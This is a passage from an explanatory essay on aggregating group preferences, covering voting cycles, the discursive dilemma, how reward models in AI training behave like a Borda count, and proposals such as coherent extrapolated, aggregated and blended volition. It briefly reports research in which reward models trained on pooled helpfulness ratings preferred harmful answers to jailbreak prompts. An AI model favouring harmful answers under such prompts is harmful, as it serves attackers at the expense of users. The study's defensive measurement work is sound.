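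The political scientist William Riker drew a much broader conclusion in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), that the outcome of a vote does not reveal a popular will. Different reasonable voting rules can pick different winners from the same preferences, and nothing in the preferences shows which rule is correct. Observers also see only votes, so they often cannot tell whether voters were sincere, or whether someone exploited a cycle by controlling the order of votes. Riker thought voting is valuable because it lets citizens remove officials, which it can do without expressing what the people want.

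Gerry Mackie replied in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that cycles are rare in practice. He re-examined the historical cases Riker had cited and argued that the evidence did not show cycles. He held that voters' preferences are usually similar enough that sensible voting rules tend to agree. He also attacked Arrow's independence condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates his point with the American presidential election of 2000. Under the condition, whether voters as a group preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush cannot depend on what they thought of Abraham Lincoln, which is reasonable because Lincoln was not standing. But it also cannot depend on what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and therefore relevant.

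Mackie's reply undermines Riker's conclusion as a general claim about democracy, but it does not remove the cycle in the town's rankings. The two positions imply that a system reporting what a group wants can test its answer by collecting full rankings, applying several reasonable rules, and checking whether they agree. If one option beats every other in a pairwise vote and also wins the Borda count and the run-off, "the town wants C" has some support that does not depend on the programmer's choice of rule. If the rules disagree, as they do here, the system should report that the residents' rankings do not settle the question.

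### Groups that contradict themselves

A similar problem affects beliefs. Suppose three councillors must judge whether the side streets can absorb the diverted traffic (p), whether the shops would survive a closure (q), and whether a closure is workable. All three agree that a closure is workable if and only if p and q are both true.

| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | yes | yes | yes |
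| Councillor 2 | yes | no | no |
| Councillor 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each councillor is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q, and rejects "p and q". Legal scholars first noticed the pattern in courts with several judges. One majority may find that there was a valid contract, another that the defendant's conduct would breach it, and a third that the defendant is not liable. The philosophers List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* because any group that reasons together can run into it.

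In their starkest example, three employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. All agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice even though each condition has a majority of two to one. If the group votes on the conditions and draws its conclusion from the results, it will accept a sacrifice that every member opposes.

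List and Pettit prove that the problem is not limited to majority voting. When the questions include two propositions and their conjunction, a procedure that accepts any combination of consistent and complete individual judgements, treats the members equally, and applies the same method to every proposition cannot always return a consistent and complete set of group judgements. The result resembles Arrow's theorem, but neither follows trivially from the other. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2004) compares the two in detail. Restricting which combinations of individual judgements are allowed also helps here. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that majority voting stays consistent if the members can be arranged in a single line so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those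 who reject it.

To be consistent, a group must therefore sometimes overrule its own majority on a question. A political party may vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then face a vote in September on cutting other spending. Even if most members oppose the cuts, the party has to accept them or revise an earlier decision. List and Pettit argue from cases like this in *Group agency* that some organisations are agents in their own right. The party holds, acts on and must defend a position on spending that no one could have predicted by tallying its members' views on spending.

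On the opposing view, a group's preference is only a summary of what its members prefer. Someone who holds this view can say that the employees have merely agreed to a procedure and are abiding by its result, and do not collectively want the pay sacrifice. Pettit wants group agents to be more than a redundant label for their members, but he rejects any mysterious force that brings them to life. In a related objection, Townsend doubts that Pettit achieves both. Pettit says that such agents are "made, not born", which raises the question of who makes them.

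The summary view seems right for the town's residents and wrong for a well-run court or party. A court's members notice contradictions, argue about which judgement to give up, and answer for the result. A hundred people who filled in ballots have done none of this. If an AI system turns their answers into a consistent programme for the town, it has decided which majorities to overrule. Ben Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition, a 2010 proposal for an AI's goals, would have a machine resolve contradictions in this way. The resulting programme may be sensible, but its consistency is not evidence that the residents form an agent with its own programme.

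### Pooled ratings in AI training

Developers of language models face the same problem whenever their raters disagree. Reinforcement learning from human feedback gives every output a single score, so it always produces a ranking, even when the raters' majority preferences form a cycle. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) identifies many points in AI development where people's preferences conflict, from the choice of training data to the choice of objective.

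Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that ordinary reward modelling still ranks outputs as a Borda count does when the ratings come from people with different preferences. The standard method, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of a rater preferring output a to output b depends on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

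Training raises the reward of an output that wins more often than the model predicts and lowers the reward of one that wins less often. The rewards stop changing when each output's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate. The actual average is the output's Borda score, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking the players in a tournament.

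If the town's residents were the raters and each pair of options came up equally often, the closure would score about 0.27 more than the open street. The reward model would predict that 57% of residents prefer the closure, when 60% actually prefer the open street. Collecting more ratings would not correct the mistake. The Bradley–Terry model treats the log odds for each pair as the difference between two scores, so the log odds around the cycle from C to T to O and back to C must sum to zero. The residents' actual choices give a sum of about 2.12 (ln 3 + ln 1.86 + ln 1.5), so no set of scores can fit them.

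The next stage of training can magnify such an error. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised case, training multiplies an output's original probability by e^(βr), where r is the output's reward and β sets how strongly training favours high-reward outputs. If a model was originally equally likely to recommend a closure or an open street, a β of 10 would make it nearly 15 times as likely to recommend the closure as the open street.

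Comparisons also fail to record how strongly people hold their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from low-income families. The information mildly annoys the majority and matters a great deal to everyone else, but a comparison records only which answer each user prefers, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone. This is a more severe version of the difficulty with Harsanyi's weights, because single comparisons do not even show how strongly one person prefers one thing to another. They acknowledge that counting intensity fully is also dangerous,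 because it gives the most influence to people with the most extreme preferences.

Their experiment pooled two equal sets of ratings, one in which people had chosen the more helpful answer and one in which they had chosen the less harmful answer. The researchers tested reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness ratings preferred the harmful answer in 3.7% of cases, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on the helpfulness ratings and 25.1% for one trained on both. To reduce this rate, they trained models to predict a spread of possible scores for each answer and judged the answer by the low end of the spread, which penalises answers on which the ratings conflict. In one version this cut the rate from 32.1% to 13.4% without reducing accuracy on helpfulness. These were small tests on models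 that are now obsolete, but they show that a pooled score can hide disagreement in the data.

In a June 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe further problems with the Borda count, including its sensitivity to near-copies of an option. If someone adds a fourth option to the town's ballot, an open street with new signs, and every resident ranks it just below the plain open street, the result changes even though nobody's opinion has. With three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third, the open street now wins with 195 points, against 155 each for the closure and the toll. Language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so the number of versions that happen to be in the training data can affect which answer scores best. A known fix is to give less weight to answers that have many close neighbors, but a developer still has to decide when two answers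 count as close.

Unanimity can fail as well. A Borda count never ranks an option below one that everybody likes less, but real reward models compute all scores from the same parameters, so they cannot set each output's score independently. The survey reports a proof that, when the score is a linear function of an output's features, training can rank an answer below one that every rater likes less. This happens when the parameters that best fit the other comparisons get this one wrong.

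Recording only which option the majority prefers in each pair still leaves the town's three options tied, because each wins one comparison and loses one.

How often ratings of AI outputs form cycles is uncertain. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites a proof that the chance of a cycle approaches certainty as the number of raters grows. The proof assumes a particular random model of preferences, while Mackie's evidence that cycles are rare comes from real politics. That evidence may not carry over to AI outputs, because politics usually offers a handful of options that parties have already arranged along familiar lines, while a language model can give countless answers to one question.

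Dong and colleagues also show that a reward model can miss a cycle because it fails to distinguish the options. If a model treated the toll and the open street as the same option, it would learn only that residents prefer a closure to "letting cars through" 57.5% of the time, the average of 75% and 40%. A model that distinguishes the two represents each option better, but no set of scores can fit the cycle. In tests on simulated preferences, ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the error from blurred distinctions fell as the models made finer distinctions, while the error from irreconcilable preferences rose. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. The rise in the second error is limited evidence of cycles, because scores can also fail to fit preferences that contain none. If 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C, there is no cycle,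 but no scores fit those figures exactly.

Asking each rater for more information can recover some of what single comparisons lose. If every rater compares only one pair of answers, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under fairly mild assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to tell such populations apart. A developer could then choose to favour answers with broad approval.

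Developers can also avoid using a single score. A maximal lottery chooses among the options at random, with probabilities set so that no other option or lottery beats it on average in pairwise votes. In the town, it would have a 50% chance of leaving the street open, a 30% chance of closing it and a 20% chance of charging a toll. If one option beat all the others, the lottery would always choose it. Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards this target by having it compete against versions of itself. Under the assumptions in the survey, the method's worst-case loss of average utility is about as small as any rule can achieve from single anonymous comparisons.

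When a chatbot that answers thousands of people varies its answers in this way, some of the disagreement among its raters stays visible. But the council has to decide about its street once, and residents who asked such a system what the town wants would get different answers on different days. A slate of statements would avoid this problem.

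## Extrapolated, aggregated and blended volition

The voting rules and training methods in the previous section take people's preferences as given. If some residents oppose a closure because they wrongly believe it would delay ambulances, a Borda count still gives their opposition full weight. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would instead have a machine correct people's preferences before combining them. He had in mind a machine far more intelligent than any human and powerful enough to reshape the world, which would combine the preferences of everyone alive.

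*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains volition with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for box A, but it is in box B. Anyone who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B, which he would have chosen if he had known where the diamond was.

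Most questions are much further from what Fred knows. Suppose he is a hunter-gatherer from a remote island, and the question is how to program a safe superintelligence. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he could become any of several different people, each of whom would write different code. Today's Fred might not recognise any of them. But he already has some relevant wishes. For example, he would not want a machine to cover the solar system with paperclips, even though he has never seen one.

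Yudkowsky names three things that make an extrapolation doubtful. Spread is the range of answers it could return. For example, whether Fred will want a banana tomorrow may depend on things nobody can predict. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would refuse a banana if he got one and complain if he didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now. He would readily accept a short-distance result once he heard the explanation, but would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one. A long-distance result would make no sense to him.

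Yudkowsky argues that people who want to help others should not extrapolate far from what those others say they want, because our guesses about each other are unreliable and we are too fond of interfering in other people's lives for their own good. If Fred, the person being helped, has heard the argument and still disagrees, his helpers should accept his answer. Nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition "when Fred himself protests". Berlin's objection to Bosanquet's real will is much the same. Yudkowsky exempts superintelligent machines from the rule because he thinks a machine that granted Fred a fatal wish, after Fred had ordered it to stop warning him, would be doing something close to murder. The exemption does not extend to a council that uses a language model to extrapolate from its residents' answers, since the model's guesses are also unreliable and the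 council is in the same position as the politician.

### The clauses of the definition

Yudkowsky defines CEV as what humanity would wish for under several changes, each stated in its own clause. If we "knew more", we would not ask for the wrong box. If we "thought faster", which he takes to include thinking better, we would replace clumsy plans with the simpler ones we would have found after another week's thought.

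The next clause, "were more the people we wished we were", changes more than beliefs. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says he is protecting Steve's victims. A mind-reading machine would show that Fred hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It would also show that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky therefore leaves the killing out of Fred's volition and classes this as a medium-distance extrapolation.

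"Had grown up farther together" requires the machine to model people influencing one another, because a person who made every decision alone in a padded cell would turn out differently, and probably less kind. Under the definition, the machine should act where people's wishes "cohere rather than interfere" and keep options open where humanity's future choices are unpredictable. People also have a say in the method. The machine has to work out which of Fred's desires he would want it to count before it works out what he wants, and the definition's last clause lets the whole process rewrite or replace itself.

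Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. Yudkowsky writes that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%. If the machine added up strengths, the smaller group would need to care more than six times as much per person to outweigh the larger one. He gives no formula, and any formula would need a way to compare the strength of different people's preferences, which Harsanyi's theorem also leaves open.

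Yudkowsky also sets a higher bar for "do this" than for "stop". Bringing about one specific result needs wider agreement and a more predictable extrapolation because it rules out nearly every other possible future, while preventing one specific disaster rules out only a small part of them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. When an extrapolation becomes too uncertain, the machine should halt in a way that its programmers can see, rather than guess.

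This asymmetry is sensible for a machine that could do irreversible harm, but it also favours the status quo. In the town, it would favour keeping the street open, because traffic already uses it and closing it counts as a "do this". A resident who thinks the traffic is dangerous could reply that closing the street is a "stop".

### A first step that may replace itself

Yudkowsky calls CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning the process that the programmers start with. Its purpose is to find out what people would want to replace it with, which might be a different AI, a constitution or a legislature. Within days of writing his rules about coherence and the higher bar for action, he decided that they might belong only to some later arrangement. If the starting process required compromise, people would have to compromise even on how to remove that requirement.

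The same concern explains why he did not propose giving each person a machine that follows their own volition. A collective process could hand control to individuals, but separate individual processes could never jointly redesign the rules that connect them. He also refused to include a bill of rights because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

Yudkowsky accepts that this leaves minorities exposed. If 80% of humanity turned out to be selfish even after extrapolation, they might allow anyone with a computer to create conscious beings and torture them, or they might vote to exclude the other 20%. He calls this "a real possibility". His safeguard is a Last Judge, a tolerant person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or reject it. The programmers may switch the machine off but not steer it, and he would allow them about three attempts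 at defining the process, because with more they would be redefining it until they got a result they liked.

Yudkowsky later defended the proposal in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on Arbital, a website for explanations of AI safety and mathematics. The article adds a more elaborate check. The machine first extrapolates the volition of everyone alive. It then extrapolates the volition of only those who contributed to the project, and uses this to approve or reject the first result as a whole. If the result is rejected, the machine repeats the first extrapolation without those parts of people that would ignore everybody else's welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition then judges the new result, and a second rejection shuts the machine down. This protects against a cruel majority, but it also gives the contributors a veto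 that nobody else has, although Yudkowsky had written in 2004 that programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else.

The choice of whose volition to extrapolate is equally disputable. Yudkowsky defends "everyone alive" as a simple boundary that people could agree on without conflict, and he would let the extrapolated humans decide whether animals or the dead should count. A reader on Arbital lists rival boundaries, including everyone who has ever lived and everyone weighted by their present influence. The reader also points out that equal weights would take influence away from most of the investors, researchers and regulators whose cooperation the plan needs.

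### Would extrapolated wishes converge?

CEV can guide a machine only if people's extrapolated wishes agree on something. Yudkowsky gives two reasons to expect this. Many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, bad reasoning or impulses that people would rather not have, and extrapolation would reduce all three. Hostile wishes also tend to cancel out, because two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, while the wishes of people who love everyone, like Gandhi, reinforce one another. He allows that humanity may want nothing coherent, in which case nobody should force the machine to produce an answer.

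Some of the disagreement in the town would probably disappear in this way. The 35 residents who prefer an open street might accept a toll if they learned that it could exempt people on low incomes, and reliable figures would settle whether a closure would reduce the shops' trade. But one resident may care more about a quiet street and another about a quick drive without either being wrong about any fact.

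Longer reflection might even make people's views diverge. In *Iterated Collective Volition Extrapolation*, Goertzel (2005) asked what would follow if minds that become much more intelligent tend to settle into one of several stable outlooks, and if the environment largely determines which one each person reaches. The machine could pick the outlook that most people would reach on average across all plausible environments, but Goertzel was uncomfortable letting that average decide the future. He did not claim that either hypothesis was true, only that neither was known to be false.

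His alternative was letting people study the first extrapolation, extrapolating them again, and repeating this until several rounds in a row roughly agreed. This gives living people a part in the process, but it also makes their agreement weaker evidence, since the later rounds might agree only because everyone had read the earlier ones.

Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, see no strong reason to expect convergence. Equally intelligent people can differ widely in their ethics, and Goertzel and Pitt attribute this partly to differences in what people have experienced and in what order. If so, giving everyone the same facts now would not remove their ethical differences.

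Arbital's defence is to require less agreement. If people coherently want not to be killed by a machine that makes paperclips, but differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the choice of toppings to them. Even a person with circular preferences among onions, pineapple and mushrooms certainly prefers pizza that isn't poisoned. If an extrapolation found no agreement even about being killed, the builders should suspect they had defined extrapolation badly.

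This reply works well for emergencies. It offers little to a council, because residents already agree that no one should be killed on the street, and they held a ballot about the rest. Treating a lack of agreement as a sign of a bad definition is also somewhat circular, because builders who discard any definition that doesn't produce agreement on the basics are relying on their confidence that the agreement exists. That confidence is reasonable about survival, but much less so about religion, family or property.

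Where wishes still conflict, the machine needs a rule for combining them, and perfect information does not stop the residents' rankings from forming a cycle. One suggestion that Yudkowsky discusses is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which imagined delegates bargain and can spend their limited influence on what matters most to them. In one form, each delegate has an equal chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Thomas Cederborg pointed out that this rewards people with monstrous wishes. Suppose 1% of delegates want to create a hell for everyone else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as the best outcome would be good. If every other dictator would produce that best outcome, worth +1, the expected value of failed talks for the majority is

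0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

The other 99% would therefore be better off giving the 1% everything else they asked for, as long as the 1% did not create the hell. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepted that this rules out such a starting point. He added that anyone who might miss a problem like this, possibly including himself, is not reliable enough to implement CEV.

### What an idealised self can tell the actual one

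CEV also depends on the premise that Fred should care what his idealised self would want. Philosophers had argued about this long before 2004, because several of them hold ideal-adviser theories, which define what is good for a person by what a better-informed version of that person would advise.

Peter Railton set out one of the best-known accounts that base a person's good on what they would want if fully informed, in a 1986 essay reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (Railton, 2003). He describes Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie does not know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie with full information and faultless reasoning. Roughly, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place. In this case, that is water or another clear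 drink.

It matters that the informed self gives advice rather than choosing for itself. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an article that the pseudonymous crazy88 co-wrote for the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with someone who wants to see a film and would benefit from looking up the times. A fully informed version of her already knows the times and has no wish to look them up, but would still advise her to.

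Critics doubt that such an adviser could always speak for the person it advises. Norlin (1995) reviews two arguments by the philosopher Connie Rosati. The first concerns a woman who freely points out her friends' faults and lacks the empathy to see how this hurts them. Her adviser needs empathy to understand the situation fully, but may then care about things that don't matter to the actual woman. Rosati holds that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and the adviser's concerns here do not. She also argues that a single adviser could not fairly compare a life of sympathy with a life of indifference to others, because appreciating each takes a different sort of person. An adviser who could become either would have no settled character from which to prefer one.

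David Sobel raised four related objections in 1994, which crazy88 and a co-author apply to CEV:

1. A person's outlook changes over time, so there are many idealised selves, and they may disagree.
2. Some lives can be judged only by living them, and living one can bias a person about the next. An adviser would have to live each life, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, by which time it might no longer see any of those lives as it did when living them.
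3. This procedure might drive the adviser mad.
4. An adviser used to perfection might regard the actual person's life as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

Crazy88 and the co-author reply that these objections count more against a definition of a person's good than against a method for estimating it, because a definition has to be right in every case while an estimate only has to be good enough. They suggest modelling many versions of a person and letting them vote and trade, which deals with the disagreement and avoids the amnesia, though they admit that the fourth objection may still hold. The essay *Against utilitarianism* similarly replies that Sobel's argument requires an adviser who never errs, a standard that no agent following any serious moral theory could meet.

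Yudkowsky answered Sobel in the discussion below *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He thinks the adviser would recommend death only if it judged a life by how far it has fallen from a previous level, as humans tend to do. In his view, extrapolation should already have removed this habit because it is inconsistent. He also denies that an adviser must adopt the outlook of each life it considers. If he became addicted to heroin, he would think heroin was an excellent idea, but he does not want this to count as a reason to give him heroin now.

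The heroin example is convincing, but it shows that information alone does not determine the extrapolation. It also needs a standard for which changes of mind count as improvements, and Yudkowsky takes that standard from the person's present values. This gives the right result for Fred, who disapproves of his own hatred, but it also means that a man who despised his own compassion would lose it in extrapolation. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends the use of such ideals against Rosati by treating them as part of a person's existing motivation. This makes the extrapolation more faithful to the person but does not necessarily make it kinder.

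Another objection is that idealising makes no sense if our desires are what make things good for us. David Enoch compares idealising to correcting a watch. We replace the battery because we want the watch to match a time that doesn't depend on it. If the watch made it three o'clock, there would be nothing to correct. Sobel's *Subjectivism and Idealization* (2009) defends idealisation against this charge. A careful test of which ice cream someone likes best would have them clean their palate between flavours. This ensures that they are reacting to the ice cream and not to toothpaste, without assuming that any flavour is correct independently of their liking. Information does the same for larger choices by showing people what their options are really like.

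Sobel's answer supports "knew more" well but gives much less support to "were more the people we wished we were", because removing Fred's hatred changes the person judging as well as the conditions under which he judges. Norlin makes the compatible point that Rosati's arguments count against full information but leave room for a more modest standard, such as all that the person is capable of knowing. Sarch (2010) would go further and reject Rosati's requirement that people must be able to care about whatever is good for them.

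Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* holds that what is right, for a given person at a given moment, is the result of extrapolating that person's mind with more knowledge, more arguments and better self-understanding. The extrapolation is therefore what "right" refers to, not just a way to estimate it. A pill that made someone want to murder would not make murder right, just as a pill that made them miscount would not change the number of apples on a table, because "right" would still refer to the extrapolation of the mind they actually have. One can sensibly ask whether extrapolated volition is good, which seems to show that the two differ, but the article replies that an identity can be true without being obvious.

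If this theory is correct, the idealised self does have authority about what is right, but each person's answer is drawn from their own mind. If Ana's extrapolation and her neighbour's disagree about the street, no answer is right for both of them. For a town or for humanity, the authority of the extrapolation therefore depends on convergence, which is the less well supported premise. Crazy88's defence also no longer applies, because the theory makes extrapolation a definition again, which exposes the theory to Sobel's and Rosati's hard cases.

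As with Bosanquet's real will, being right about a person's good would not by itself permit anyone to impose it. Railton claims only that learning what we would want if fully informed tends to weaken a misguided desire, and he expects that people usually judge their own interests better than others do. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) argues that a person's informed self could not reasonably want that person to acquire desires it could not justify to them. This would limit extrapolation to something like Yudkowsky's short and medium distances.

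Yudkowsky wrote that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would be under no obligation to agree with one. He defends it as fair, arguing that if someone is going to build such a machine anyway, extrapolating everyone's volition is the least selfish thing that person can do. The argument has some force in that case, but a council deciding about a street can show residents the facts and ask them again.

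### Aggregating the wishes people already have

In *Coherent Aggregated Volition*, Goertzel (2010) objects that extrapolation could override wishes that no one should override. He retells the story of Fred and Steve with a marriage in place of the murder. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is clever and attractive. A machine reads his mind and finds that Susie reminds him of his mother, that he thinks sex appeal is a bad reason to marry, and that he hopes one day to be free of lust. A Fred who felt less of this attraction would be disgusted by the match. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, Fred's volition does not include marrying Susie.

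The two cases have the same structure, and most people would want the machine to intervene only in the first. This suggests that our judgment about the original story depends largely on Steve's right not to be killed, rather than on Fred's deeper wishes. Goertzel adds that part of Fred's life is discovering for himself that he does not love Susie in the right way, and that a machine which arranged the world around his predicted discovery would take this from him. There may also be no single prediction to make. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses people who would prefer the alternative to whichever life they chose. A man like that would wish he were single if he married, and married if he stayed single.

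Coherent aggregated volition (CAV) therefore starts from the goals and beliefs people have now. Goertzel treats the two together because people usually state goals in terms that depend on beliefs. His machine searches for a single set of goals and beliefs that does as well as possible on four criteria:

1. Consistency: the set does not contradict itself.
2. Compactness: the set has a short description.
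3. Average similarity: the set is close to the sets that members of the population hold.
4. Evidence: the facts support the beliefs in the set.

Goertzel and Pitt illustrate the difference between CAV and CEV with the example of Bob, who often feels a strong urge to kill all Martians but aspires to be non-violent. CEV would remove the urge because it conflicts with Bob's aspiration. CAV would remove it because few people share it and it does not fit well with other human values. CAV is less intrusive but offers less protection, since a hatred that most people shared could survive. Goertzel accepts that CAV would inherit more of humanity's bad side, and suggests measuring people's views when they are in a reflective mood or encouraging them to reflect beforehand.

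The three councillors from the discursive dilemma show how much the criteria leave open. They judged whether the side streets can absorb the traffic (p), whether the shops would survive (q), and whether both are true. Let the distance between two sets of answers be the number of questions on which they differ. The majority's answers (yes, yes, no) are only three steps in total from the councillors' own, one from each, but they contradict themselves. Only four sets are consistent:

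| p, q, "p and q" | Distance to councillor 1 | Distance to councillor 2 | Distance to councillor 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Three sets tie at 4, so similarity alone does not determine which one to choose. Each set exactly matches one councillor's opinions. If the machine broke the tie at random, it would be presenting a single councillor's view as the view of all three councillors.

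A programmer can break the tie by changing how the machine measures distance. The programmer could leave out "p and q" because it follows from the other two answers. The totals then become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the machine reports that a closure is workable. Alternatively, the programmer could count "p and q" double because the council has to act on it. The totals then become 6, 5, 5 and 6, and the machine reports that a closure is unworkable. Replacing the mean distance with the median makes (no, no, no) the closest set, with a median distance of 1 compared with 2 for the others. The machine would then reject both p and q, even though two of the three councillors accept p and two accept q.

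The other criteria help little. All four sets are consistent, and none is clearly more compact, because each amounts to one verdict on p and one on q. The remaining criterion is evidence, and a traffic survey might well show that the side streets cannot handle the traffic. But if the survey settles the matter, the councillors' opinions contribute very little to the answer. If p and q had been goals, such as whether quiet matters more than convenience, no survey could have settled them.

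Goertzel lists many such free parameters, including the type of average, the weights on the four criteria, the measure of evidence and the language in which the machine measures compactness. He calls this "a feature not a bug", because he sees CAV as a way for thoughtful people to produce a family of acceptable goal systems, though they may well argue about the settings. He suspects that CEV would have as many parameters if anyone stated it as precisely, and that whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie might depend on one of them. That comparison seems fair. Because of these parameters, a system built on CAV can report only the aggregated volition of a town under particular settings, not a single definitive one.

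In experiments with a reasoning program, Goertzel tried to repair inconsistent sets of beliefs by replacing one belief at a time. The result was sometimes very different from the original set, even when there was a consistent set close to it. He warns that CEV might likewise move step by step to beliefs far from any that people hold. CAV avoids this danger by searching directly for the nearest consistent set.

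### Blends and vetoes

Readers took CAV to mean an average of people's views, which Goertzel had not intended. In 2012, he and Pitt therefore renamed the core idea coherent blended volition (CBV), a term that the Taiwanese politician Audrey Tang later took up. They borrowed the idea of a conceptual blend from the cognitive scientists Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner. A blend selects key elements from several ideas and combines them into a new whole that resembles each of its sources and makes sense by itself.

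If half the street's residents wanted it closed all day and the other half wanted it open all day, an average would close it for twelve hours, which might suit nobody. A blend would start from their reasons. If one side worries about children walking to school and the other about reaching the pharmacy, the council could close the street for the school run and reserve parking by the pharmacy for the rest of the day. The council could not work out this plan from the residents' preferred hours alone, because the plan depends on their reasons.

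Goertzel and Pitt propose that people create the blend by talking to one another. They cite a method, described by Adam Kahane and Peter Senge, that helped opponents in South Africa find a peaceful way out of apartheid. People with conflicting views work through possible futures together in great detail. This builds trust, draws attention away from slogans, and can produce ideas that neither side would have had alone. Software could support the discussion, and an AI might moderate it or summarise each round. But Goertzel and Pitt think that people are probably better than a machine at defining their collective values, and that tools for serious discussion are easier to build than a machine that extrapolates minds.

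Goertzel and Pitt accept that such a discussion may involve much of the extrapolation in CEV, since people learn facts, reconsider arguments and influence one another. Unlike in CEV, the participants actually go through this process, as they do in a deliberative poll. People in a room can work through futures in detail, but Goertzel and Pitt give no tested way of doing this with billions of participants. They complain that online services mostly encourage short exchanges between people who already agree.

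Everyone who will live with a blend must also agree that it captures "enough of the essence of their own view". Read literally, this condition gives each person a veto. LessWrong's *Coherent Blended Volition*, a short encyclopedia entry, follows this reading and describes a solution "with which no human would disagree".

A literal veto would make CBV unworkable for any large group. If each person independently had a 99% chance of accepting a blend, all 100 residents of the town would accept it about 37% of the time. With 1,000 people, the chance would be about one in 23,000. When no blend passes, the existing arrangement continues, so those who benefit from it have a reason to refuse. A veto also has the flaw that Cederborg found in the parliamentary model, because someone whose central aim is to dominate others could refuse any blend that didn't let them do so enough.

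Goertzel and Pitt word the requirement more mildly in their introduction, where the blend must be "broadly acceptable" and the parties must agree "to some extent" that it includes enough of their views. A party may be a whole group, as in South Africa, where negotiators did not need the consent of every citizen. Agreeing that a plan contains enough of one's view is also easier than agreeing that it is the best plan. A driver could accept that the school-run closure adequately reflects her concerns and still vote against it.

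This weaker version avoids deadlock, but someone must decide who counts as a party, who may accept on its behalf, and how many refusals are too many. The 25 toll supporters can hold up the blend if they count as one party, but not if the council groups them with the closure supporters as people who want to restrict cars.

The condition works better as a limit on what the council may say than on what it may do. Residents who find too little of their view in a blend could refuse to let the council present it as theirs, and the council would then have to present it as the position of only those who accepted it. The town could still decide what to do about the street by an ordinary vote, so a refusal would not give one resident control over the other 99.

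## Collective intelligence: when many people judge better than one

The town's council also needs answers to some questions that don't depend on what anyone wants. "Will closing the street cut pollution?" is one of them, once the council has decided what to measure, such as the average pollution level across the town a year after the closure. Air monitors could then show that most residents had been wrong. No instrument could show that they were wrong about "Do we want it closed?", because the answer consists of what they want.

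An AI system could put either question to the 100 residents and count the answers the same way, but collective intelligence applies only to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* calls questions like the first "correctness-apt" and adds that the right answer must not depend on who votes or how they vote.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, Condorcet described voting cycles and also showed when a majority is a good judge. His result assumes that a question has two possible answers, that every voter has the same probability of being right, and that voters' errors are independent, so one person's mistake doesn't make anyone else's more likely. If the probability of being right is above one half, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its reliability approaches certainty.

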